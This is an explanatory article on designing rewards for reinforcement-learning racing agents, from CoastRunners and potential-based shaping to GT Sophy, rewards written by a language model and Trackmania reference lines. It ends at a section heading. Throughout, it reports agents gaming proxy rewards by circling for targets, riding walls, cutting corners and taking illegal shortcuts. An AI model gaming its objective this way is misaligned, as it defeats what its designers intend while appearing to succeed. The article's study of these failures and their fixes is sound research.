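Replaying an agent's actions can't expose a loophole in the reward, so the designer has to look for the fault in the reward function. The best-known example is *CoastRunners*, a boat racing game that OpenAI trained an agent to play. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress, though most people would say the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that OpenAI expected the score to reflect how well a player raced, and had put the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

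The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each circle so that the targets had just reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, and it didn't finish the race, but it scored on average 20% higher than human players. The higher score doesn't mean that it drove better, since most people would have been trying to reach the finish.

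### A course with ten checkpoints

A small invented course shows why circling pays. It has ten checkpoints, ten steps apart, and each gives a reward of 1 every time the boat passes it. The boat reaches the first checkpoint at step 11 and the tenth, which is also the finish, at step 101. Finishing gives another 10 and ends the episode. With a discount factor of 0.99, the return for an honest run is

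(0.99¹⁰ + 0.99²⁰ + … + 0.99¹⁰⁰) + 10 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 6.0 + 3.7 = 9.7

Suppose the boat instead stays near the first checkpoint and passes it again every four steps, forever. Its return is

0.99¹⁰ + 0.99¹⁴ + 0.99¹⁸ + … = 0.99¹⁰ / (1 − 0.99⁴) ≈ 23

A time limit doesn't solve the problem. The circling boat exceeds the honest run's total on its 14th pass, at step 63, so any limit long enough for the boat to finish also lets it collect more reward by circling.

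The designer could raise the finishing bonus, but on this course it would have to exceed about 46 to make the honest run better than circling. On a course twice as long, it would have to exceed about 110, because the boat reaches the finish later and discounting shrinks the bonus more. If the agent found a loop of two steps instead of four, even the original course would need a bonus of about 108. The designer can't choose a safe bonus without knowing the fastest loop, which the designer didn't foresee.

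### Paying once, or charging for the way back

A more direct fix is to reward each checkpoint only once. The circling boat then earns 0.9 in total, while the legitimate run still earns 9.7.

This repair requires a larger state. If the state contains only the boat's position and speed, the agent can't distinguish a checkpoint that will give a reward of 1 from one that has already given it, so it can only learn an average of the two cases. The designer has to add a record of which checkpoints have already given their reward. If they can do so in any order, the record is ten yes-or-no flags, with 1,024 possible combinations. If the order is fixed, a single number from 0 to 10 is enough.

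Rewarding each checkpoint only once stops the circling, but it can still change the best route. Suppose the course forks near the end. One branch reaches the finish in 10 steps, and the other takes 20 steps with an extra checkpoint halfway. With a reward of 1 for the checkpoint, 10 for finishing, and a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the short branch is worth 10 × 0.99¹⁰, or 9.04, measured from the fork. The long one is worth 0.99¹⁰ + 10 × 0.99²⁰, or 9.08, so the agent takes the slower branch.

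Another fix is to penalize the agent for going back. *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes an agent that had to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. The first experiments rewarded the agent for riding toward the goal but didn't punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. Slides from a Brown University course (2024) describe a similar risk with a soccer robot that gets an extra reward for reaching the ball.

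*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) gives a simple numerical version of the bicycle's problem. Every step has a reward of −1, reaching the goal earns 100, and the designer adds 3 for each step in the right direction. A step forward now earns 2 and a step back loses 1, so the agent gains 1 each time it goes forward and back. If it can repeat this without limit, it will eventually earn more than the reward for reaching the goal. If the designer also subtracts 3 for each step back, the two steps together have a reward of −2, the same as before the designer's changes.

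If the designer of the boat course similarly subtracted 1 whenever the boat crossed a checkpoint backward, a circling boat could avoid the penalty by going around the end of the checkpoint and approaching it from the front again, much as an ultra shortcut gets a kart back behind the finish line without losing a lap. To prevent this, the penalty has to depend on where the boat ends up rather than which line it crosses to get there.

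### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave the general form of such a charge. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state s. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the ordinary reward plus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

On the boat course, the potential could be 0 before the first checkpoint, 1 between the first and second, and so on. The only ordinary reward, or base reward, is now the 10 for finishing.

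Consider a loop of four steps. The boat passes the first checkpoint, which pays 0.99 × 1 − 0 = 0.99. It spends one step beyond it, which pays 0.99 × 1 − 1 = −0.01. It then returns to the water before the checkpoint by any route, which pays 0 − 1 = −1, and spends a final step there, which pays nothing. With discounting, the loop pays

0.99 − 0.99 × 0.01 − 0.99² × 1 + 0 = 0

The same cancellation happens for any route and any potential. Over an episode of N steps, which takes the agent through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_N, the discounted sum of the added rewards is

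[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … + γᴺ⁻¹[γΦ(s_N) − Φ(s_N₋₁)]

Each bracket adds a term that the next one subtracts. The first contributes +γΦ(s₁) and the second −γΦ(s₁), the second contributes +γ²Φ(s₂) and the third −γ²Φ(s₂), and so on. Everything in the middle cancels, which mathematicians call telescoping, and leaves

γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

If the episode never ends and the potential stays within fixed limits, γᴺΦ(s_N) shrinks to zero. The added rewards then total −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does. This changes every policy's return from a given starting state by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* (2023) point out that a near-best policy also stays exactly as close to the best, and that Porteus had published a similar result in 1975.

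*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) explains that the proof still allows individual steps of a loop to earn added reward. If the potential is negative, even a whole loop can earn some. Suppose the boat is at a potential of −5 and makes a four-step loop. The loop earns 5 × (1 − 0.99⁴), or about 0.2. Without the loop, the boat would collect 5 in added rewards over the rest of an endless episode. The loop delays those rewards by four steps, which reduces their value to about 4.8, so the total is 5 in both cases.

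Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If a designer adds any other kind of reward for moving between states, it will change the best policy in some environment. A designer who knows the course may still be able to show that a particular bonus is harmless there. But Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) show in *Calculus on MDPs* that partial knowledge often isn't enough. They proved that even when the designer knows some moves are impossible, only potential-based rewards are safe in every environment that fits this knowledge, provided the agent might be able to choose between the remaining moves. They compare the potential to height in a gravitational field, where the energy needed for a journey depends only on where it starts and ends.

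Krakovna and colleagues attribute the *CoastRunners* failure to shaping that wasn't potential-based. This is correct but incomplete, because by OpenAI's account the targets supplied the game's score rather than supplementing a reward for racing. If OpenAI had only converted the targets into a potential, all policies would have had the same return and the agent would have had nothing to learn. The designer also needs a base reward for what the agent is supposed to do, such as finishing the race.

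### Where an episode ends

Most races end, so the term γᴺΦ(s_N) doesn't vanish. If the agent can choose between endings with different potentials, this term can change the best policy. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two endings, each one step from a state with potential 0. The first has a base reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the second has no base reward but a potential of 1,000. With shaping, the first gives a total reward of 100 + 10γ and the second gives 1,000γ. The agent therefore prefers the second ending, which has the lower base reward, whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. Designers nearly always set γ, the discount factor, much higher than that.

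The remedy is to set the potential to zero in whatever state the episode ends, including when it ends in a crash or at a time limit. A stretch of water where time runs out in one episode can still have its normal potential in another where the boat passes through. Grześ shows that giving no shaping reward on the last step isn't enough, because the states just before the two endings could have the same misleading difference in potential.

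On the boat course, the start also has a potential of zero, so the added rewards sum to zero over any complete episode. Finishing the course without circling returns 10 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 3.7, and circling returns nothing. The agent still gets about 1 at each of the first nine checkpoints, which helps it learn. The last step subtracts the 9 of potential the boat has built up and adds the finishing reward of 10. If the boat sinks just before the finish, it also loses 9 but gets no finishing reward.

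### A course that closes on itself

A lap of a circuit is itself a loop, so a potential that depends only on position adds no net reward for completing one. Suppose the potential is the car's lap progress, from 0 to 1. Ignoring discounting, the car gains about 1 as it drives round, then loses it all at the line, where its progress drops from nearly 1 to 0. If the base reward for a lap is also 1, the agent gets almost no reward for the step that completes the lap. Driving laps is still the best policy, but the added rewards discourage the agent from taking that last step.

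The designer can fix this by setting the potential to the number of completed laps plus the fraction of the current lap completed. Crossing the line then raises the potential from, say, 1.99 to 2.00. The state must include the lap count, since a car at the same spot on its second and third laps now has different potentials.

The proof still works if the car drives forever, even though the unlimited lap count seems to break the condition that the potential stay within fixed limits. This is because the count grows at most in proportion to the number of steps, N, while 0.99ᴺ shrinks much faster.

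### The same fault in two places

Because of this cancellation, mistakes in the potential don't change the best policy. Suppose the top of a wall near the start counts as part of the course beyond the ninth checkpoint, much like the wall on Choco Mountain in *Mario Kart 64*. A car that touches it goes from a potential of 0 to a potential of 9 and receives a reward of 8.91. If it drops back to the road on the next step, it loses 9, which discounting reduces to 8.91. If it stays on the wall forever, it loses 0.09 per step, and these discounted losses also add up to 8.91. In both cases, the car gains nothing from touching the wall.

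The same fault in the base reward can change the best policy. If the designer gives a reward of 1 for every checkpoint the car appears to advance, with no penalty for going back, the car gets 9 each time it touches the wall, and the agent will learn to hop on and off it. If the base reward is instead 10 for a valid finish, and touching the wall satisfies the validator, the car can turn round and finish at step 21. This gives a discounted return of 10 × 0.99²⁰, or 8.2, compared with 3.7 for a legitimate run. Adding a perfect potential wouldn't help, because shaping preserves whatever policy is best under the base reward, even if that policy is an exploit.

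This suggests that the designer can put rough estimates, such as lap progress, into the potential and keep the base reward for a few events that the program can check strictly. If the estimate depends on something the game stores, such as the progress value in *Mario Kart Wii*, the state has to include that too.

A designer who finds a mistake in the potential can correct it during training. Bahrpeyma reviews a 2012 theorem by Devlin and Kudenko, which shows that the potential can change over time as long as each step subtracts the old potential of the state the agent leaves and adds the discounted new potential of the state it enters. Automatic methods for converting any bonus into this form need more care. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) notes that one such method can change the best policy after all.

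But the proof is only about which policy is best, and an agent may take a long time to find that policy. A false potential of 9 on a wall could attract an agent early in training and waste many episodes. Even a sensible potential may not help much. Müller and Kudenko (2025) show that a potential's usefulness depends on the size of the base rewards and on the values the agent assigns to actions before learning begins, and that shifting the potential can improve learning. In a test on a humanoid robot, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that potential-based shaping sped up learning only marginally. Its main advantage there was that the designer didn't have to choose the sizes of the added rewards as carefully.

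### Reward machines

The record of passed checkpoints can be written as a small program of its own. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define a reward machine as a finite set of states with rules for moving between them. At each step, a separate labelling function reports which events have just happened, such as the car crossing a checkpoint. The machine uses this report to choose its next state and the reward. A machine for a circuit with two checkpoints needs only three states:

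| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for checkpoint 1 | Car crosses checkpoint 1 | Waiting for checkpoint 2 | 0 |
| Waiting for checkpoint 2 | Car crosses checkpoint 2 | Waiting for the line | 0 |
| Waiting for the line | Car crosses the line | Waiting for checkpoint 1 | 1 |
| Any | Anything else | No change | 0 |

This is essentially SuperTuxKart's rule, in which each checkpoint activates the next. The agent chooses its actions based on both the car's state and the machine's state. The reward may depend on what happened long ago, but the machine's state records everything relevant about the past, so ordinary training methods still apply.

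A reward machine has a finite number of states, so it can't store how many laps a car has completed in an endless race. It can keep track of a three-lap race with a separate set of states for each lap, and it can give a reward of 1 for every lap forever, as in the table.

Toro Icarte and colleagues also give the training procedure access to the machine's rules. After each action, their method calculates, for every possible machine state, the reward the machine would have given and the state it would have entered next. The agent learns from all these cases at once, so even when it reaches checkpoint 2 too early, it still learns how to get there.

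A test of this approach used a simulated cheetah-like robot with six joints, which had to run back and forth between two points. Each completed lap earned a reward of 1,000, and an episode lasted 1,000 steps. By the end of training, the robot averaged nine laps per episode. The robot did no better than random, even after 30 million steps, when trained with a standard algorithm that received the machine's state as input but didn't use its rules in this way.

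Another of their methods split the task up and learned to reach each point as quickly as possible. It completed only about six laps because the robot arrived at full speed and overran the turn. The more successful agent learned to slow down beforehand. A racing agent trained separately for each checkpoint could make the same mistake by entering a corner too fast to take the next one well.

The potential can also be derived from the reward machine itself, but the rule about endings then causes a side effect. In one of Toro Icarte and colleagues' examples, an agent must bring coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations, which would end the episode. Their method gives each unfinished machine state a negative potential and every ending a potential of zero, as the proof requires, so breaking a decoration earns an added reward of 0.9 or 1. Delivering the coffee is still the best policy,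 but an agent at the beginning of training is rewarded for breaking a decoration.

Writing the checkpoint rule as a machine makes its logic easier to inspect, but it doesn't make the rule correct. If the labelling function registers a crossing when a car drives under a bridge, the machine moves to its next state. Poorly spaced checkpoints are still a problem, because a car can shorten the lap by turning back.

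### When is a proxy safe to optimize?

All these repairs deal with particular faults. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked whether a proxy can be safe against every such fault. They call two reward functions hackable if the functions rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Suppose the true reward is given only for finishing, and the proxy reward is given for each crossing of a checkpoint. The honest run then ranks above circling under the true reward but below it under the proxy, so the two reward functions are hackable.

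Their main theorem shows that if the agent can follow any policy, including ones that choose actions at random with any probabilities, only two kinds of proxy are unhackable. One ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, and the other gives every policy the same return, so the agent can't learn anything from it.

The reason is geometrical. A policy's expected return is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward for taking that action in that state multiplied by how often the policy does so, with later visits counting for less. Each policy is therefore a point in a space of visit counts, and each reward function is a direction in which returns increase. If two reward functions point in different directions, some small change in visit counts raises the return under one and lowers it under the other. When the available policies fill a solid region of this space, some policy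 always produces such a change. Restricting the agent to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't help, because these also fill a solid region.

Potential-based shaping passes this test because it lowers every policy's return by the same amount, which leaves their ranking unchanged. It can make the objective easier to learn, but it doesn't simplify the objective itself.

Useful unhackable proxies do exist if the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies, because there are gaps between the policies. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that cleans some combination of three equally important rooms. A reward for cleaning the attic and the bedroom never ranks two combinations in the wrong order, although it ignores the kitchen. A reward that counts only the attic can get the order wrong, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms.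 *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that the theorem about finite lists also requires that the policies' visit counts not all lie on a single line.

The same paper extends the main theorem to faults in the simulator. It calls two models of the world exploitable if, under the same reward, some policy does better than another in one model and worse in the other. A simulated wall that a car can clip through could cause such a reversal even if the reward were perfect. The paper proves that when the agent can choose from a large enough set of policies, two models that give different rankings are always exploitable, unless one of them makes all policies equally good. Restricting the agent to a finite list of policies offers less protection here than it does for rewards, since for some lists no useful pair of models is safe. However, the paper finds that an agent can avoid reversals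 above a chosen size if it plans only a limited distance ahead.

These results use a very strict definition of hackability. On the boat course, suppose the true reward is 10 for finishing, and the proxy adds 1 the first time the agent reaches each checkpoint. Ignoring discounting, an agent that always stops after the fifth checkpoint has a true return of 0 and a proxy return of 5. Another agent sinks before the first checkpoint nine times out of ten and otherwise finishes, so its average true return is 1 and its average proxy return is 2. The proxy is hackable because it ranks the first agent higher, while the true reward ranks the second higher. Yet finishing every time earns the highest return under both rewards. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, and that a hackable proxy doesn't necessarily lead to hacking.

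Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a less strict definition in 2024, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts. It starts from a reference policy, such as ordinary driving, under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. The proxy is hackable if its best policy has a lower true return than the reference policy. By this definition, rewarding every crossing is hackable if the reference policy sometimes finishes, because circling never does. Rewarding each checkpoint only once is not hackable on the simple course, where the best policy under the proxy is to finish.

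A designer often can't tell which of several plausible proxies is closest to the true reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) therefore trains a policy against a set of proxies that are correlated enough with the true reward. If the set for the boat course included one proxy that rewarded every checkpoint crossing and another that rewarded each checkpoint only once, circling would score well under the first and badly under the second, while an honest run would score 9.7 under both.

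## What have trained racing agents done with progress rewards and penalties?

Researchers who train racing agents usually reward an agent for every metre it advances along the track, rather than for reaching checkpoints. Rewarding distance is like placing a checkpoint every few centimetres. The researchers then add penalties for the unwanted ways of advancing that the agent finds. Much of this work uses *Gran Turismo*, a PlayStation series by Polyphony Digital with realistic physics and tens of thousands of human lap times for comparison.

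### Walls that steer the car

Fuchs, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to drive alone against the clock. They wanted the shortest possible lap time, but a lap time is a single number that arrives after hundreds of actions and doesn't show which of them helped. They therefore paid for progress along the centre line. If cp_t is the position of the car's nearest point on that line at step t, the reward is

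r_prog = cp_t − cp_(t−1)

Driving backward costs as much as driving forward earns, so an agent does worse by shuttling back and forth than by simply driving on.

Discounting caused a different problem. With progress as the only reward, the agents didn't brake at all and ground along the walls through sharp corners. Braking for a corner loses metres immediately and regains them only later, when they count for less. The agents acted ten times a second during training, and the discount factor for the faster of the two cars was 0.982 per step, so a metre gained five seconds later counted for 0.982⁵⁰, or about 40%, of a metre gained at once.

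A fixed penalty for touching a wall didn't help. Depending on its size, the agent either ignored it or braked fully and stood still, so as not to risk touching anything. What worked was a penalty that grew with the square of the car's speed:

r_t = r_prog − c_w |v_t|² while the car is touching a wall, and r_prog otherwise

Here v_t is the car's velocity, and Fuchs and colleagues set c_w to 0.0005. Doubling the speed at which the car touches the wall quadruples the penalty, just as it quadruples the car's kinetic energy.

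An invented example shows why the fixed penalty could fail in two opposite ways. Suppose a beginner touches a wall on half of all steps, whatever its speed, and each step lasts a tenth of a second. Its average reward per step is its progress in metres minus half the penalty:

| Penalty per step of contact | Standing still | 20 metres per second | 60 metres per second | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
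| Fixed at 5 | 0 | −0.5 | 3.5 | Full speed into the walls |
| Fixed at 15 | 0 | −5.5 | −1.5 | Standing still |
| 0.005 × speed² | 0 | 1 | −3 | Driving slowly |

When the penalty for hitting a wall is proportional to the square of the speed, halving the speed halves the progress reward but quarters the penalty. So even an agent that often hits walls can always get more reward by driving at some low speed than by stopping. As it learns to avoid the walls, it can drive faster without the penalty outweighing the progress reward.

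With this reward, the agent lapped in 1:15.913, while the fastest of 52,303 human players had managed 1:16.062. It also beat every player in two other combinations of car and track. A game update in April 2020 changed how the faster car drove, so the old human times were no longer comparable. After five days of training on the new version, the agent again beat the best human, by 0.089 seconds.

Fuchs and colleagues also limited how far the agent could move the steering and pedals between frames, based on what a person can do with a real steering wheel. The limit did not significantly change lap times. An expert player who studied the agent's driving said a person could technically follow the same line, but would hit the wall in 999 out of 1,000 attempts.

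The NASCAR driver Ross Chastain used the wall in a real race at Martinsville Speedway in October 2022. On the last lap, he needed two more places to qualify for the championship final. He kept the throttle down, let the outside wall guide the car through the last two corners, and passed five cars. He said he had learned the move from a video game. NASCAR let the result stand, but announced in January 2023 that it would penalize the move from then on under an existing safety rule.

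Riding the wall wrecks the car, so it made sense for Chastain only because the race was almost over. Heavy discounting puts an agent in a similar position at every corner, because any reward it later loses from riding the wall counts for little.

### GT Sophy

Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, extended this approach to races against other cars. Their agent, GT Sophy, needed a much longer reward function, which they tuned by hand:

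| Part of the reward | What the agent receives |
|---|---|
| Progress | Metres gained along the centre line, but nothing while off course |
| Off course | A penalty of time off course × speed² |
| Wall | A penalty of time in contact × speed² |
| Tyre slip | A penalty when tyres slide in a different direction from where they point |
| Passing | Metres gained on each nearby opponent, minus metres lost |
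| Any collision | A fixed penalty, whoever is at fault |
| Hitting a car from behind | A penalty that grows with the square of the difference in velocity |

The car was off course when at least three of its tyres were out of bounds. Wurman and colleagues used the game's own check for this, because kerbs and some of the tarmac beyond the track's edges count as in bounds.

The first two rows describe different ways to discourage corner cutting. Where a track doubles back, a car that crosses 20 metres of grass can jump 600 metres ahead in measured progress. If the reward counted progress made off course, the penalty would have to outweigh all 600 metres. GT Sophy's reward doesn't count the jump, because it happens while the car is on the grass, so the penalty only has to discourage driving on the grass.

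Wurman and colleagues tested an agent trained without the off-course penalty. On the Lago Maggiore circuit, 90% of its laps stayed within bounds, compared with 98% with the penalty. Its average lap was also slower, at 115.07 seconds instead of 114.47, so the penalty seems to have helped the agent learn to drive faster as well as stay on the course.

Cars exceed 300 km/h at the Circuit de la Sarthe, home of the Le Mans 24-hour race, and squaring such speeds produced enormous off-course penalties. For that track, Wurman and colleagues made the penalty proportional to speed instead, then doubled it in the first and final chicanes, where cutting the corner was especially tempting. They also withheld the passing reward in those chicanes. Like Nintendo's patches to particular courses, these changes were local repairs, and they didn't work perfectly. In the final races against human champions, both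 GT Sophy and the humans received several small penalties for leaving the course, particularly in the last chicanes.

### Passing and blame

Rewarding progress alone didn't teach the agent to win races. If the car in front was fast enough, the agent followed it and collected a large reward without risking a crash. The passing reward gave it a reason to overtake. Wurman and colleagues made this reward symmetric, with a matching loss for being overtaken, so that the agent couldn't gain reward by repeatedly letting a rival by and passing it again.

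The passing reward may also have encouraged hasty moves. GT Sophy took the first chance to pass on a straight, sometimes leaving the opponent enough room to use its slipstream and pass back. Wurman and colleagues describe this as a weakness in strategy. Discounting could contribute, because at ten steps per second and a discount factor of 0.9896, losing a place five seconds after gaining it cancels only about 59% of the reward.

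Collisions between cars were harder to handle than contact with walls. In real and simulated racing, judges called stewards decide who caused a collision and whether it deserves a penalty, considering how it affected the cars afterward. Sony AI's *Don't Cross That Line* explains that the agent could detect contact with another car but not whether it was to blame. Wurman and colleagues tried several formulas for blame. As they modelled blame more closely, the stewards and test drivers found the agents much too aggressive.

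The researchers settled on penalizing every collision, with extra penalties for the kinds that stewards would probably punish. This rule is unfair to a car that someone else hits, but it stops an agent from avoiding the penalty by finding collisions that the formula blames on the other driver. At Sarthe, raising the penalty made the agent very timid, much as a large fixed wall penalty had made the earlier agent stand still. The researchers therefore added a more selective penalty there for rear-ending or sideswiping a car on a straight, and for most collisions in corners.

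GT Sophy's training opponents mattered as much as its reward formula. It became too aggressive when it trained only against the game's built-in drivers, and less competitive when it trained against an aggressive opponent. It also had to practise against cars that braked earlier than it would have, because hitting a cautious human driver from behind would bring a penalty.

Wurman and colleagues used human judgment again after training. They saved thousands of policies, filtered them by lap time, collisions and time off course, and tested the rest. A committee then reviewed the results and videos, and professional test drivers raced against the finalists. This process resembles a moderator's review of a speedrun more than a reward function, because people could reject a policy for behaviour that no formula had penalized. The champions beat GT Sophy by 86 points to 70 in July 2021. After changes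 to the training, the network and the rewards, GT Sophy won the October rematch by 104 to 52, although it still received two penalties for excessive contact at Sarthe.

One of the paper's referees was impressed by the results but pointed out how much human guidance they required, including for the "rather multi-faceted reward function", according to Nature's *Reviewer Comments & Author Rebuttals*.

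### The price of a metre off the road

Later *Gran Turismo* agents drove by camera. Vasco, Seno and colleagues (2024), in *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo*, gave theirs a small image of the road ahead and measurements that a real car could make, such as its speed and acceleration. (During training, a second network that estimated future reward also saw the shape of the course.) They used a simpler off-course penalty:

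r_off = −(s_t − s_(t−1)) |v_t|

Here s_t is the total time that at least three tyres have spent outside the track limits. Time multiplied by speed is distance, so the penalty is roughly the number of metres driven off course. The wall penalty has the same form but uses time in contact with the wall. Vasco and colleagues added the off-course penalty to stop the agent from cutting corners and the wall penalty to stop it from using walls to change direction quickly.

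*A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo* (Lee, Seno and colleagues, 2025) uses the same two penalties in races against 19 opponents and lists the reward weights. Progress has a weight of 1, driving off course 10 and touching a barrier 20. If the game measures everything in metres and seconds, each metre driven off course cancels ten metres of progress. Cutting a corner that is 120 metres long by road and 70 metres across the grass would then earn 120 for progress and lose 700 in penalties.

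With these weights, if progress counts even off course, a shortcut increases the total reward when it skips more than ten metres of centre line for each metre driven on the grass. Few corners allow this, but crossing the 20 metres of grass between two distant parts of a track, as in the earlier example, would bring a penalty of 200 and a progress reward of 600. A designer who relies on a penalty alone has to check the map for such places or put walls there.

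The agent also learns from the penalties exactly where the limit is. At one chicane at Monza, Vasco and colleagues found that their agent drove closer to the track limits than the fastest human and slowed down far less, which gained it 0.24 seconds. If the penalty applies only when at least three tyres are over the line, a car with two tyres over gets no penalty. This isn't a loophole if the sport allows it, but a designer who wanted the whole car on the road would have to penalise the agent as soon as any tyre left the course. A later version of GT Sophy's reward does this.

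The camera agents did well under these rewards. Vasco and colleagues' agent beat the best of more than 130,000 human players on each of three tracks, doing so in 94% of its laps at Monza and nearly all of its laps on the other two. Lee and colleagues' agent could start last and still finish ahead of all 19 computer-controlled drivers, by a larger margin than a human champion achieved.

### Rewards written by a language model

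Since experts took so long to tune the reward function, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues tried to automate the work in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025). They told a language model to design rewards for an agent that should "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". In each of four rounds, the model wrote ten reward functions, and a filter picked five for training. A second model compared the trained agents in pairs, using videos and driving data, and chose the best. One of the researchers then described that agent's faults, and the first model used this feedback to revise the reward.

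Ma and colleagues used a separate rule for testing because they had seen some agents gain an advantage by taking illegal shortcuts. They measured how long each agent spent off course and how long it spent touching other cars. To set the limits, they trained five copies of GT Sophy and used the worst time among them on each measure. Any agent that exceeded a limit counted as finishing last.

They repeated the whole process ten times for each of three methods:

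| Method | Agents within the limits | Agents that placed better than GT Sophy |
|---|---|---|
| Several rewards per round, with human feedback | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One reward per round, with human feedback | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Several rewards per round, with feedback from a language model | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The language models could write rewards for very fast agents, but they needed a person's comments to produce well-behaved agents reliably. Ma and colleagues analysed 200 reward functions from the most successful method, and all of them included terms for progress, collisions and track boundaries. Balancing these terms was harder than including them, and the models had guessed the weights while writing the code.

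Ma and colleagues then tuned the weights of two poorly performing reward functions to match the best one as closely as possible on a set of recorded drives. The tuned rewards matched the target almost perfectly, but agents trained on them didn't always behave the same way. One finished higher than before but collided more. The recorded drives can't include everything a newly trained agent will try, so two rewards can match on all of them and still lead to different driving.

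Ma and colleagues also found no strong relationship, across all the generated rewards, between how closely a reward matched the one experts wrote for GT Sophy and how well its agent placed. They could judge a reward only by training an agent on it and watching what the agent did.

### Reference lines in Trackmania

*Trackmania* has no built-in measure of how far along the track a car is. *Autonomous racing in Trackmania* describes two ways around this used in TMRL, a free program for training driving agents. For an older game in the series, TMRL's developers used the car's speed as the reward. They later considered this naive, because a good driver sometimes has to slow down. A car could also earn this reward by circling at full speed.

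For the 2020 game, a person drove the track once to record a path. The program divides this path into equally spaced points, and the reward at each step is the number of points the car has passed since the previous step. The recorded run doesn't have to be fast or well driven, since the agent gets no reward for copying its speed.

TMRL's agent was still slow, taking about 44 seconds on its test track, while the best human took 34. Neinders compared it with GT Sophy and found that the two used the same kind of algorithm and similar rewards but received different inputs. TMRL's agent received only the distance to the edges of the road, while GT Sophy also received the shape of the next six seconds of track. Hall of Dreams reports that when Neinders gave the *Trackmania* agent similar information, its time fell to 38.4 seconds, close to the average human's 37. A designer who sees an agent drive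 badly may therefore blame the reward when the fault is in the agent's inputs.

Linesight, a project for the older *Trackmania Nations Forever*, also follows a recorded path. According to TrackMania RL's *Getting started*, a guide to an extended version of Linesight, a script turns a saved replay into "virtual checkpoints", half a metre apart by default. These exist only in the training program, so the game doesn't require the car to pass them.

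By early 2024, Linesight's agent had driven ESL-Hockolicious, one of the game's most contested maps, in 54.06 seconds after 80 hours of training at nine times normal speed. That time would have tied for 20th place among human runs that took no shortcuts. Linesight has since beaten ten of twelve prestigious world records in the game's official campaign. Its developers classify all these runs as tool-assisted and tell users not to submit them to the official leaderboards.

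The programmer Yosh used a temporary reward to teach an agent the neo-slide, a way of keeping speed through slow corners. The move requires a precise sequence of steering and braking, and a bad attempt is worse than none. The agent had probably done neo-slides by accident without learning that they were useful. Yosh gave it a large bonus for every neo-slide, whether it helped or not, and removed the bonus once the agent had mastered the move. Leaving the bonus in place would have changed which policy earned the most reward. After the bonus was gone, the agent kept sliding everywhere at first, but gradually dropped the slides that didn't save time. Further training can therefore remove a habit that an earlier reward created, at least when the habit lowers the agent's reward.

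Yosh's agent set a time of 29.00 seconds on the simplest of its three maps. Wirtual, who had spent over 10,000 hours learning the game, needed more than ten hours to beat it by two hundredths of a second. The next day, Linesight announced a time half a second faster than either.

### What a reference line hides

Wirtual beat Yosh's agent without using any of the legal shortcuts players had found on its maps. Linesight's result on ESL-Hockolicious should also be compared with runs that don't use shortcuts. Agents like these can drive a known route extremely well and still miss a faster one, partly because of how they measure progress.

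Suppose the points on a reference line are half a metre apart, and a legal jump takes the car 600 metres further along. If the program looks for the nearest point anywhere on the line, the agent gets credit for 1,200 points when it lands, but it would get the same credit for an illegal jump past a compulsory checkpoint. If the program searches only the next 20 points to prevent such leaps, it loses track of the car after the legal jump, and the agent earns nothing for the rest of the run, even if it finishes in record time.

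An agent can also miss a shortcut because it doesn't look far enough ahead. Hall of Dreams describes Linesight's reward as the distance travelled along the reference line over the next seven seconds. At 50 metres per second, normal driving earns 350 metres in that time. Suppose a shortcut leaves the line for eight seconds and rejoins it 600 metres further on. Normal driving would cover only 400 metres in eight seconds, so the shortcut saves four seconds. But within the seven seconds that count, the shortcut earns nothing and normal driving earns 350 metres, so the agent stays on the road. Human players compare finishing times, so the delay doesn't deter them.

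The reference line can also be wrong. *Measure of Progress*, part of the documentation for another *Trackmania* training program, tells users to display the line in the game and inspect it before training. This can catch a line that cuts through a wall or misses a turn, but it can't reveal a faster route that nobody has thought of. Once players find one, the designer can drive it, even slowly, and use the recording as the new reference line.

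## How should a lap reward be built and tested?

A designer can find many faults in a reward function with arithmetic, before training an agent on it. For example, an invented circuit is 5,000 metres long, and the car has a top speed of 80 metres per second. The agent drives alone, picks an action ten times a second, and has to complete one lap, starting just past the line. A good driver averages 50 metres per second and finishes the lap in 100 seconds.

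### Building the reward

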